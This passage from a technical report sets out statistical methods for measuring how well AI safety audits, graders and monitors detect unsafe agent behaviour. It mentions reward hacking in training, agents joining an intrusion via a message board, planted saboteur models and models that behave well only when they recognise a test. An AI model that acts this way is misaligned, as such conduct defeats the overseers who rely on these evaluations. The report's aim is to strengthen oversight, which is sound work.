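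A different bias can make an evaluation look worse than it is, because developers usually fix the problems they catch before release, and those problems then cause no incidents. If a developer's evaluation catches nine problems out of ten, only the tenth can become an incident, so a sensitivity estimate based only on incidents would be zero. Evaluators can reduce this bias by also counting problems caught early. For example, Anthropic rolled back three days of training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after noticing signs of reward hacking. That should count as a hit for its training checks, even though no incident resulted.

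### Estimating how many cases remain unseen

Evaluators can use two incomplete searches to estimate how many cases both missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose one search of a set of transcripts finds 40 cases, another finds 30, and 20 cases appear in both. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40 cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases. If its 30 cases are half the total, there are 60. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases from the two searches and *m* in common, the estimated total is

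$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together, the searches found 50 different cases (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate imprecise, and an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 50 to 70.

The main assumption is that finding a case in one search doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other. This fails when both searches find the same easy cases. Suppose there are really 100 cases, half easy and half concealed, and each search finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the concealed ones. On average, the results would be:

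| | True cases | First search | Second search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Concealed | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 45 | 32.5 |

The formula gives a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 cases. Together the searches have found about 57 different cases, so an evaluator would conclude that only about 5 remain unseen, when the real number is about 43.

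The size of the error depends on how closely the two searches agree about which cases are easy. If they find average shares $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ of the cases, and *c* is the covariance between a case's chances of being found by each, then approximately

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2}{\bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + c}$$

When *c* is zero, the estimate is about right. When the same cases are easy for both searches to find, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, both averages are 0.45 and *c* is 0.1225, which again gives an estimate of 62. Evaluators can't calculate *c* from the two searches alone, because they don't know the chances of finding the cases that both missed. Cases that neither search can find have no effect on the estimate, however many there are.

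Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its wider search found those three and one more. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that there are no others to find. But Anthropic knew about all four when it ran the wider search, and anything that made an incident hard to recognise in the first search could have done the same in the second.

The estimate can also be too high if the searches look for different things. METR received one set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, and another of 1,196 that mentioned the main message board. Together the sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so about 180 must have been in both. The formula would then give a total of about 1,900, which would mean that both searches missed about 600. That estimate isn't sensible, because an agent could show signs of the intrusion without using the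 board, or use the board without joining the intrusion.

To check for missing transcripts more reliably, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Because the sample came from the board itself, the check didn't depend on how OpenAI had searched the transcripts. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, the check favoured agents that posted often and could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere.

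An evaluator who wants to use capture and recapture should therefore make the two searches as different as possible, while keeping the same case definition and covering the same runs. For example, one search could use a language model to read the transcripts, while the other checks network records for unexpected connections. The people running each search shouldn't see the other's results until both are finished. If the searches still seem likely to favour the same cases, the evaluator should report the estimated total as a probable underestimate.

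## Estimating sensitivity when the reference standard is imperfect

An evaluation's *apparent sensitivity* is the share of the reference standard's positive cases that the evaluation flags. If the reference standard misclassifies some cases, apparent sensitivity can be far below or far above the true sensitivity, depending largely on whether the evaluation misclassifies the same cases.

### When the mistakes are independent

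Suppose an evaluator scores an audit against human labels for a large set of transcripts. The audit has sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the labels have sensitivity *Se*<sub>R</sub> and specificity *Sp*<sub>R</sub>, and *p* is the prevalence. The audit and the labels err independently if, among transcripts with the same true status, the audit is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the label is wrong.

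A positive label can arise in two ways. The reader may have found an unsafe transcript, which happens in a share *p*·*Se*<sub>R</sub> of all transcripts, or wrongly labelled a safe one, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*<sub>R</sub>). The audit flags a share *Se* of the unsafe transcripts and a share 1 − *Sp* of the safe ones, so

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{p\,Se\,Se_R + (1-p)(1-Sp)(1-Sp_R)}{p\,Se_R + (1-p)(1-Sp_R)}$$

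Take a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a thousand, an audit with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and labels with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million transcripts would then give these numbers on average:

| | Transcripts | Labelled positive | Labelled positive and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 800 | 720 |
| Safe | 999,000 | 999 | 10 |
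| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,799 | 730 |

The apparent sensitivity is 730 out of 1,799, or about 41%, although the audit actually finds 90% of unsafe transcripts. More than half of the positive labels are wrong, and the calculation counts a miss whenever the audit correctly leaves one of those transcripts unflagged, as it does for almost all of them.

The 200 unsafe transcripts that the readers missed do not bias the sensitivity estimate here, because the audit also flagged about 90% of them. If the labels had a specificity of 100%, they would give the correct sensitivity however many unsafe transcripts the readers missed. The estimate also depends heavily on prevalence. If one transcript in ten were unsafe, the same audit and labels would give an apparent sensitivity of 89%. When a behaviour is rare, the most useful way to improve a reference is therefore usually to remove false positives, for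 instance by having a second person read every transcript that the first labelled unsafe.

### When evaluation and reference make the same mistakes

Suppose there are 100 unsafe transcripts, and the audit and the readers both detect the 50 obvious ones and miss the other 50. Measured against the readers' labels, the audit's sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 50%.

The size of the error depends on the same covariance that spoils capture-recapture estimates. If the labels contain no false positives and *c* is the covariance between a case's chances of being found by the audit and by the readers, then

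$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = Se + \frac{c}{Se_R}$$

In the example, *c* is 0.25 and both sensitivities are 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1.

An audit's apparent sensitivity also rises when it wrongly flags the same safe transcripts that the readers mislabelled as unsafe. In the earlier example, the audit wrongly flagged 9,990 safe transcripts, which could include all 999 that the readers mislabelled. If so, its apparent sensitivity would be 1,719 out of 1,799, or 96%. The audit and the labels would have the same error rates as before, so the bias can't be worked out from those rates alone.

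It is doubtful that errors are independent when both the evaluation and the reference are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer. The overlap was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Multiple-choice questions are very different from sabotage, so we can't infer from this how often two graders miss unsafe behaviour in the same transcript. But it is a good reason not to assume independence when validating a grader against a stronger model from the same company. OpenAI's use of one grader for both its forecasts and its deployment measurements is the extreme case, because the overlap is complete.

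### Reviewing only the flagged transcripts

Even if every label is correct, sensitivity calculated only from labelled transcripts will be wrong if readers choose which transcripts to label based on what the audit flagged. Suppose an audit flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. Readers check all 1,000 and confirm that 90 are unsafe. They also read a random 990 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts and find one more that is unsafe. Among the transcripts they read, the audit found 90 of 91 unsafe ones, a sensitivity of 99%. But one in 990 suggests that about 100 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts are unsafe, which would make the sensitivity 90 out of 190, or about 47%.

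That figure does not account for sampling. The readers read every flagged transcript but only one in a hundred of the rest, so the one case they found among the unflagged transcripts represents about 100. The audit's estimated sensitivity is therefore 90/(90 + 100), or 47%.

In general, each confirmed case should count in inverse proportion to its chance of being read. If *π* is that chance for a given transcript, and *y* is 1 when the transcript is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, then

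$$\widehat{Se} = \frac{\sum_{\text{read and flagged}} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{all read}} y_i/\pi_i}$$

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The chance that a random transcript is both flagged and unsafe is 1% × 9%, or 0.09%. The chance that it is unflagged and unsafe is 99% × 1/990, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is the first chance divided by the sum of the two, or about 47%.

Medical researchers call the underlying problem *verification bias*. Patients with a positive scan usually get a more invasive confirmatory test, but most patients with a negative scan don't. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies. He also reanalyses a liver scan given to 670 patients. Doctors confirmed or ruled out disease in 324 of the 474 patients with positive scans, but in only 79 of the 196 with negative ones. The scan's sensitivity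 was 91% among the patients they checked. Broemeling's corrected estimate is 83%, and simply weighting the published counts gives 85%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to check them was unrelated to whether they were ill. Doctors probably violate this assumption, because they investigate people who look unwell. An AI evaluator can make sure it holds by choosing at random which unflagged transcripts to check. Picking suspicious-looking transcripts instead will find more cases, but nobody will know how to weight them.

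Evaluators can compare the sensitivity of two audits without reading any transcripts that neither audit flagged. Suppose both audits cover the same transcripts and readers check everything that either one flags. If the readers confirm 90 cases for the first audit and 60 for the second, the first is 1.5 times as sensitive, whatever the total number of cases.

#### How large the random sample should be

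One case in 990 transcripts is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the number of cases among the unflagged transcripts runs from about 3 to 560, so the audit's sensitivity could be from 14% to 97%. The next table shows how the interval would narrow as more transcripts are read, assuming the audit missed 100 cases and each sample contained its expected share of them.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Cases found | Approximate 95% interval for sensitivity |
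|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1 | 14% to 97% |
| 9,900 | 10 | 33% to 65% |
| 24,750 | 25 | 38% to 58% |

Precision depends mainly on how many missed cases turn up, so an evaluator can plan the sample around that number. Suppose readers have confirmed *C* flagged cases, *U* transcripts are unflagged, and the evaluator guesses that the sensitivity is *S*. The audit has then missed about *C*(1 − *S*)/*S* cases, and to find *k* of them the readers need to check roughly

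$$n = \frac{k\,U\,S}{C\,(1-S)}$$

unflagged transcripts. Aiming for ten finds is reasonable if sensitivity may be near 50%, and here it means reading about 11,000. Fewer finds will do for a better audit, because missed cases then make up less of the total, but each one takes more reading to find. At a true sensitivity of 90%, a sample of 29,700 would contain about three missed cases and give an interval of roughly 75% to 98%.

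Readers can save time by concentrating on transcripts the grader scored just below its threshold. Suppose they read half of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and one in 40 of the other 94,000. They find 40 cases in the first group and one in the second. The estimated number of missed cases is 40 × 2 + 1 × 40 = 120, and a third of that comes from a single transcript. This approach works well for near misses but is much less useful for behaviour the grader failed to detect at all, because those transcripts have the lowest scores and readers see few of them.

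### Rechecking only the disagreements

Readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly call one safe transcript in a thousand unsafe, a sample of 990 would yield about one apparent missed case even if the audit had missed nothing. Having an expert recheck only that transcript may seem sufficient, because the audit and the readers already agree about the other 90.

In *discrepancy analysis*, medical researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference and give a further test only to patients whose results conflict. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reports that this method is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. To illustrate the bias with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are unsafe. The audit (the new test) finds 60 of them, and the reference finds 80. Each also wrongly flags 90 safe transcripts, and their errors are independent.

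| Verdicts | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Label after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 48 | 9 | All 57 unsafe |
| Only the audit positive | 12 | 81 | All correct |
| Only the reference positive | 32 | 81 | All correct |
| Both negative | 8 | 729 | All 737 safe |

Even after a perfect recheck of the disagreements, 101 transcripts count as unsafe, and the audit flagged 69 of them. Its apparent sensitivity is 68%, compared with a true value of 60%, and its apparent specificity is 91%, compared with a true value of 90%. The recheck corrects every error except those the audit and the reference share. The nine shared false alarms count as hits for the audit, and the eight shared misses no longer count as misses. A perfect recheck of the disagreements can therefore overstate an audit's accuracy but never understate it. The overstatement would be larger if the audit and the reference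 were similar language models, because they would share more errors.

Some newer versions of discrepancy analysis also recheck a sample of the agreements. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think more research is needed to establish whether these versions remove enough of the bias. If the sample is random and the recheck is reliable, the evaluator can use the weighting formula above. In the example with 91 confirmed cases, a simple precaution is for the expert to recheck all 91 without knowing which ones the audit flagged.

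### Correcting for known error rates

When someone has already measured the reference's specificity, an evaluator can estimate how many of its positive labels are wrong and subtract them. Suppose there are *N* transcripts, of which the reference labels *e* positive, the audit flags *g*, and *a* are both labelled positive and flagged. If errors are independent,

$$Se = \frac{a - (1-Sp_R)\,g}{e - (1-Sp_R)\,N}$$

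In the example with a million transcripts, *a* is 730, *g* is 10,890 and *e* is 1,799. The formula gives (730 − 11)/(1,799 − 1,000), or 90%, which is the true sensitivity.

This rearranges a method that Staquet and colleagues published in 1981. In a 2021 study, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared it with a rival method by Brenner, using simulated data in which they knew the truth. When errors were independent, Staquet's method was accurate, while Brenner's was generally further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. In the introduction's biopsy example, Staquet's method gives the corrected sensitivity of 89%, whereas Brenner's gives 50%.

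Staquet's method becomes very unstable when the condition is rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. In the example, suppose an earlier study had estimated the specificity of the labels at 99.95% instead of 99.9%. The corrected sensitivity would be 56%. With an estimate of 99.85%, it would be 239%.

Such impossible answers also occur with real data. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues got a sensitivity of 104% when they applied the method to a laser device for detecting tooth decay, in a sample where the reference found decay in about 5% of teeth. They warn that this can happen when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. The prevalence of most unsafe behaviour would be far below 10%. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing the audit on a set with more positive cases, but then has to argue that those cases are as hard to find as real ones.

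Both methods failed in the simulations when the audit and reference had substantially correlated errors. A sensitivity estimate above 100% may indicate correlation, but it can also arise by chance when errors are independent, and an estimate below 100% does not guarantee that they are independent. One of the seven correction methods in the 2019 review gives upper and lower bounds on sensitivity instead of a single value, which seems better suited to evaluations whose errors may be correlated.

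### Combining several references

When the reference's error rates are unknown but several imperfect references are available, evaluators can combine them into a *composite reference standard* using a rule fixed in advance. For example, a transcript might count as unsafe if either a human reader judges that the agent broke a rule or the network records show that it did. The composite must exclude the audit's own verdict, because otherwise some of the audit's flags would count as correct by definition.

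The choice of rule can change the estimated sensitivity more than the choice of references can. Suppose two references each have the same error rates as the labels in the first example, and their errors are independent of each other and of the audit's errors.

| Rule for a positive label | Sensitivity of the composite | Specificity of the composite | Audit's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
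| One reference alone | 80% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Either reference positive | 96% | 99.8% | 30% |
| Both references positive | 64% | 99.9999% | 90% |

Accepting a positive label from either reference finds more cases, but it also adds false positives, which lower the audit's estimated sensitivity. Requiring a positive label from both gives the correct estimate, even though it misses over a third of cases. The estimate is no longer correct if some cases are easier to find than others, because requiring both labels then favours blatant cases, as unanimous expert labels do. An evaluator can calculate the audit's sensitivity under each rule. If the two results differ greatly, the reference probably needs more work before anyone relies on either figure.

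#### Expert panels

With a panel, experts discuss each case instead of applying the fixed rule, and their agreed verdict counts as the truth. This assumes that discussion corrects individual mistakes and that the panel doesn't tend to miss the same cases as the evaluation. A panel works poorly when the experts lack the evidence to decide, as with the disputed labels of intent.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much a conclusion can depend on who supplied the labels. They asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, once alone and once with help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help, a statistically significant gain.

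Then a radiologist and two trainees graded the images without seeing the original labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as intermediate, neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The apparent benefit had come mostly from the 23 ambiguous images, where the AI steered students towards the collection's label. The classifier had been trained on labels from the same collection, so some of the students' improvement may have come from following that collection's labelling conventions.

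Leaving out the ambiguous images, rather than relabelling, was the main reason for the smaller gain. Baltay and colleagues found a similar, non-significant benefit when they scored the same 27 images against the original labels. As a better test of relabelling, they kept all 50 images and counted the ambiguous ones first as healthy and then as diseased. The benefit was not significant either way.

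It is also unclear whether the panel was right. Before discussion, its members' agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison, students' answers on the 27 images improved slightly after they saw the AI's advice. The study is good evidence that the result was unstable, but not that the panel's version is correct. Someone validating a sabotage grader can run the same check with little extra work by scoring the grader against a second team's labels, then testing whether any change in the score comes from the labels or from dropping the hard cases.

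### Latent class models

A *latent class model* does not need a trusted reference. It treats the truth as unknown and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often several tests agree and disagree.

Whether sensitivity can be estimated with an imperfect reference standard depends partly on whether the data provide at least as many independent pieces of information as there are unknowns. Two tests on one group of patients produce four counts (both positive, both negative and two kinds of disagreement), which provide three independent pieces of information. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Three tests on one group provide seven pieces of information for seven unknowns. Two tests in three groups provide nine pieces of information for seven unknowns, if each test is equally accurate in every group and prevalence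 differs between the groups.

In *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, Hartnack, Nilius and colleagues (2023) used a latent class model with two tests and three groups to reanalyse a rapid antigen test for Covid. The data came from 1,462 people at a Swiss testing centre who had symptoms, had been exposed to an infected person, or needed a test for some other reason. When PCR, the usual laboratory test, was treated as a perfect reference, the antigen test's estimated sensitivity was 65.3%. The latent class model gave an estimate of 82.7%, with an interval of 66.8% to 100%.

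The increase comes almost entirely from the model's estimate that PCR had a specificity of 97.7%, which implies that about 30 of the 141 positive PCR results were wrong. The antigen test had missed 49 of those 141 people, so treating 30 of the results as false positives greatly raises its estimated sensitivity. Alternatively, PCR may have been right and the antigen test may have missed people who carried little virus. Hartnack and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine the true value. They also doubt that the antigen test was equally sensitive in all three groups. The groups' prevalences were rather similar, which makes the estimates less precise.

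Models can allow for correlated errors, but the data may not show which kind of correlation to assume. According to the 2019 review, models that assume different kinds can all fit the data well and still give different estimates of sensitivity.

When the data provide too little information, the estimates depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. Broemeling describes a study that gave two imperfect tests for an intestinal infection to 162 refugees. Without prior information, the uncertainty in both sensitivities was almost as large as the estimates. Adding an expert panel's opinions made the estimates look much more precise.

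Evaluators could easily misuse this method with language models. Suppose three graders all find the same 50 obvious cases out of 100, and none finds the other 50 or raises a false alarm. Their verdicts fit a model in which there are only 50 cases and every grader is perfect. As with capture-recapture, the graders need to work in very different ways. Even then, the result is better treated as one scenario among several than as a measurement.

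### Validating a grader

Researchers need to validate a grader before using it as a reference or reporting the rates it measures. The most direct method is to have people label a random sample of the transcripts that the grader will be used on, including ones it did not flag, and weight the results as above. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, had people label 500 responses without knowing which model had produced each one, whether the method was in use, or the judge's verdict.

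People and the judge model in that study gave these labels:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge's sensitivity for unsafe responses was 98% and its specificity was 86%. The overall agreement of 91% does not show this difference, which matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If only one response in a thousand were unsafe, the same judge would label about 14% of responses unsafe.

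The sample should test the output that people act on, which isn't always the grader's opinion. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Validating the judge's notes would have given a high sensitivity, even though the gate failed none of the 100 conversations.

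The study comes from the company that runs the assistant. It counts defects in some places and conversations in others, so its figures don't give a single detection rate. The wiring fault is still clear, and the same fault would be easy to make in a system that monitors agents for sabotage.

### Correcting the rate that a grader reports

Once people have measured a grader's errors, evaluators can use them to correct its estimate of how common a behaviour is. If the true rate is *θ*, the grader will flag a share

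$$m = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

of transcripts. Solving for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{m + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of add-ons as flawed, then corrected that rate for the classifier's errors. In 200 add-ons with checked labels, the classifier's sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%. The corrected rate is (0.261 + 0.942 − 1)/(0.825 + 0.942 − 1), or 26.5%.

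The correction is tiny because, largely by chance, missed flaws and false alarms almost cancel at that prevalence. If the classifier had reported 5%, the corrected rate would be −1%, which probably means the true specificity is higher than that measured on 137 harmless add-ons.

#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. With *n* graded transcripts, *n*₀ human-labelled safe ones and *n*₁ human-labelled unsafe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

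$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{n_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Grading more transcripts shrinks only the first term in the numerator. When the behaviour is rare, the last term is close to zero, and most of the uncertainty comes from the middle term, for specificity. For a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, and a true rate of 0.1%, 1,000 human-labelled safe transcripts would give a 95% interval from zero to about 0.35%, however many transcripts the grader had read. Narrowing the interval to between 0.05% and 0.15% would take about 25,000 labelled safe transcripts. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how many transcripts of each kind to label.

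Small samples can also make a grader look perfect. If it catches all eight unsafe transcripts in a sample, entering its sensitivity in the formula as exactly 100% leaves out the uncertainty in that estimate. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each count before calculating the interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) deals with the same problem by drawing 200,000 sets of plausible error rates and recalculating the result for each.

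Related cases need to stay together when calculating an interval for sensitivity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare 65,704 pairs of review comments on 82 scientific papers. To get an interval, the study repeatedly resampled whole papers and the judge's error rates. Resampling individual pairs would have treated many comments on one paper as independent evidence. An agent evaluation would similarly resample whole tasks or models.

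The correction fails when a grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because the grader then flags safe and unsafe transcripts equally often and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply as a grader approaches that point. The coffee assistant's gate flagged nothing, so its measured rate was zero and its specificity was 100%. Its sensitivity may also have been zero, in which case the formula gives 0/0.

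An alternative is *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from a random sample that both people and the grader have labelled. In its simplest form,

$$\hat\theta = \text{rate found by people in the sample} + (\text{grader's rate overall} - \text{grader's rate in the sample})$$

Suppose people find the behaviour in 1.2% of the sample, while the grader flags 2.2% of the sample and 2.0% of all transcripts. The grader's rate in the sample is 1.0 percentage point too high, and subtracting that from 2.0% gives an estimate of 1.0%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the sample must represent the transcripts being measured. Rogan and Gladen's correction also works with a sample that contains more unsafe cases than real traffic does, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method,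 and it is useful for rare behaviours because a random sample may contain no positive cases.

#### Whether the error rates carry over

The assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same across settings is often hard to defend. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a response to an attack prompt is harmful. Their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, so a judge validated on one combination could do much worse on another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* likewise treats using one set of error rates for several models as an assumption that needs justification.

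The grader's error rates can also vary within one model's traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that oversamples content with high risk scores. If the grader makes more mistakes on risky content, error rates from a validation set chosen for convenience will give the wrong correction. The paper's solution is to draw the validation sample by the same random procedure as the main sample and apply the same weights.

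If a grader has the same error rates for two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. That factor is 0.85 for the *SARSteer* judge, which would therefore understate an improvement by about 15%. *SARSteer* concludes that its measured improvement is, if anything, too small. But the judge's false alarms came from responses that mentioned a dangerous topic without helping. If the method changes how often a model writes such responses, the judge's error rates will differ with and without the method, and the measured improvement could be too large.

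*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* recommends the safer approach of measuring error rates separately for each model and correcting each rate before comparing them. Where there are too few labels for that, an evaluator can at least work out how much error would change the conclusion. In that study, when each rate was allowed to be wrong by up to five percentage points, only one of three differences still had a definite direction.

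The allowance should include systematic errors, which all point the same way. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, flipped its judge's labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that the ranking of models barely changed. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random errors tend to affect all the models' scores to a similar degree, but a judge that consistently misses one model's way of misbehaving could put that model at the top of the ranking in every simulation.

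## What can be concluded when no case is found

An evaluation that finds no unsafe behaviour puts an upper limit on the plausible rate of that behaviour, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. This limit is often much higher than readers expect, especially when the evaluation misses some of the unsafe behaviour that occurs.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* transcripts independently and at random from some kind of use, examines them with a perfect evaluation, and finds them all safe. If a share *θ* of such transcripts is unsafe, the chance of this result is (1 − *θ*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *θ* at which the chance drops to 5%:

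$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-\theta) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *θ* is small, ln(1 − *θ*) is almost exactly −*θ*, which gives the *rule of three*:

$$\theta \leq \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100,000 transcripts contain no unsafe behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3 per 100,000 transcripts. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one unsafe transcript more than 95% of the time. By the same calculation, an evaluator who wants to claim a rate below one in a million needs 3 million transcripts with no unsafe behaviour.

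This bound holds only if the transcripts are independent. Suppose the 100,000 transcripts come from 500 randomly chosen tasks, each run 200 times. If the model sabotages every run of some tasks and no run of the others, repeating a task adds no information. The evaluator has in effect examined 500 cases, and the bound is 3 in 500, or 0.6% of tasks.

### Allowing for missed cases

An evaluation with sensitivity *s* finds an unsafe transcript in a share *sθ* of draws, so *sθ* takes the place of *θ* in the derivation:

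$$\theta \leq \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With a sensitivity of 40%, the bound after 100,000 clean transcripts rises from 3 to 7.5 per 100,000, the same bound that 40,000 clean transcripts would give with perfect sensitivity.

The sensitivity *s* has to describe the whole procedure, including human review. In the AISI audit, people dismissed as false alarms all the flags they reviewed, so their ability to recognise sabotage matters as much as the grader's. If a grader flags 80% of unsafe transcripts and the reviewers recognise half of those, *s* is 40%.

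The evaluator also has to estimate *s*, usually from a small sample. Suppose the evaluation found 8 of 20 planted transcripts. The estimate is 40%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is 22%, calculated from the binomial distribution as for auditing games. Using that limit gives a bound of about 14 per 100,000.

This bound can fail in two ways. The true sensitivity may be below 22%, or the main sample may have contained no detected case by luck. Each has a probability of at most 5%, so the chance that at least one happens is at most 10%, and the evaluator can claim only 90% confidence. To claim 95%, they can allow 2.5% for each, which raises the 3 in the formula to 3.7 and reduces the lower limit on sensitivity to 19%.

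| Sensitivity used | Upper bound per 100,000 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, assumed | 3 | 95% |
| 40%, treated as exactly known | 7.5 | 95% |
| 22%, the 95% lower limit from 8 of 20 | 14 | At least 90% |
| 19%, the 97.5% lower limit from 8 of 20 | 19 | At least 95% |

At 90% confidence, finding 80 of 200 planted transcripts instead of 8 of 20 would lower the bound from 14 to about 9. Examining 200,000 clean transcripts instead of 100,000 would lower it to about 7. Examining more clean transcripts is often cheaper because a grader can do it, but it doesn't help if the planted transcripts were easier to recognise than real ones.

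#### Keeping the units the same

The sensitivity in this formula has to be measured per transcript. Sensitivity per model is usually much higher, because an audit gets many chances to catch a model. Suppose a model planted as a saboteur misbehaves in 100 of the transcripts an audit collects, and the audit has a 3% chance of recognising each one. If its misses are independent, the audit catches the model about 95% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05.

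An evaluator who put 95% into the formula would get a bound of about 3 per 100,000. With the correct figure of 3%, the bound is 100 per 100,000.

### Clean audits of whole models

As in the introduction, the sensitivity used in Bayes' rule should be the sensitivity for whole models. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers a 10% suspicion to about 1.6% when sensitivity is 85%, and to 7.1% when it is 31%. These two sensitivities are illustrative, though the spread between them resembles the spread between kinds of planted model in AuditBench.

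The result depends just as much on the initial suspicion. If that were 50%, the same audits would lower it to 13% and 41%. An evaluator can't choose the initial suspicion for every reader, so it is more useful to report each audit's sensitivity and let readers apply their own starting figure.

A developer might base the initial suspicion on its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the same argument for a method of developing software. If the method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, and the observer began with no view of how reliable it was, the expected chance of success next time is

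$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten successes with earlier products give a probability of 11/12 that the new one will also succeed, which leaves a doubt of about 8%. The paper adds that the new product has to resemble the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Language models pose a further problem, because the only reason to believe the earlier models were safe may be that similar audits found nothing.

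Repeating a clean audit may not help much. If each audit had an independent 31% chance of catching an unsafe model, it would take seven clean audits to lower a 10% suspicion that the model is unsafe to below 1%. If the audit always misses the same 69% of unsafe models, the first clean audit lowers the suspicion to 7.1% and repeating it lowers it no further.

### Conditions that the sample leaves out

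The rule of three limits the rate only under conditions like those in the sample. Suppose a coding agent misuses production credentials whenever it gets them. One real task in a thousand involves such credentials, but none of the test tasks do. The evaluator has no evidence about these tasks, so the only safe assumption is that all of them could go wrong. If *w* is their share of real use, the bound becomes

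$$\theta \leq (1-w)\,\frac{3}{n\,s} + w$$

If a perfect evaluation finds no case in 100,000 transcripts, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour is about 103 per 100,000. With 100 million transcripts, it is still about 100 per 100,000. Adding even a few thousand tasks with credentials would lower the bound far more than the extra transcripts do.

For this calculation, the evaluator needs to know which condition is missing and how common it is, which is impossible for a trigger nobody has thought of. The same problem arises when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, since every test transcript then comes from a condition that is absent in real use.

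Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that the reliability of ordinary software always depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### Sampling more where failures are likely

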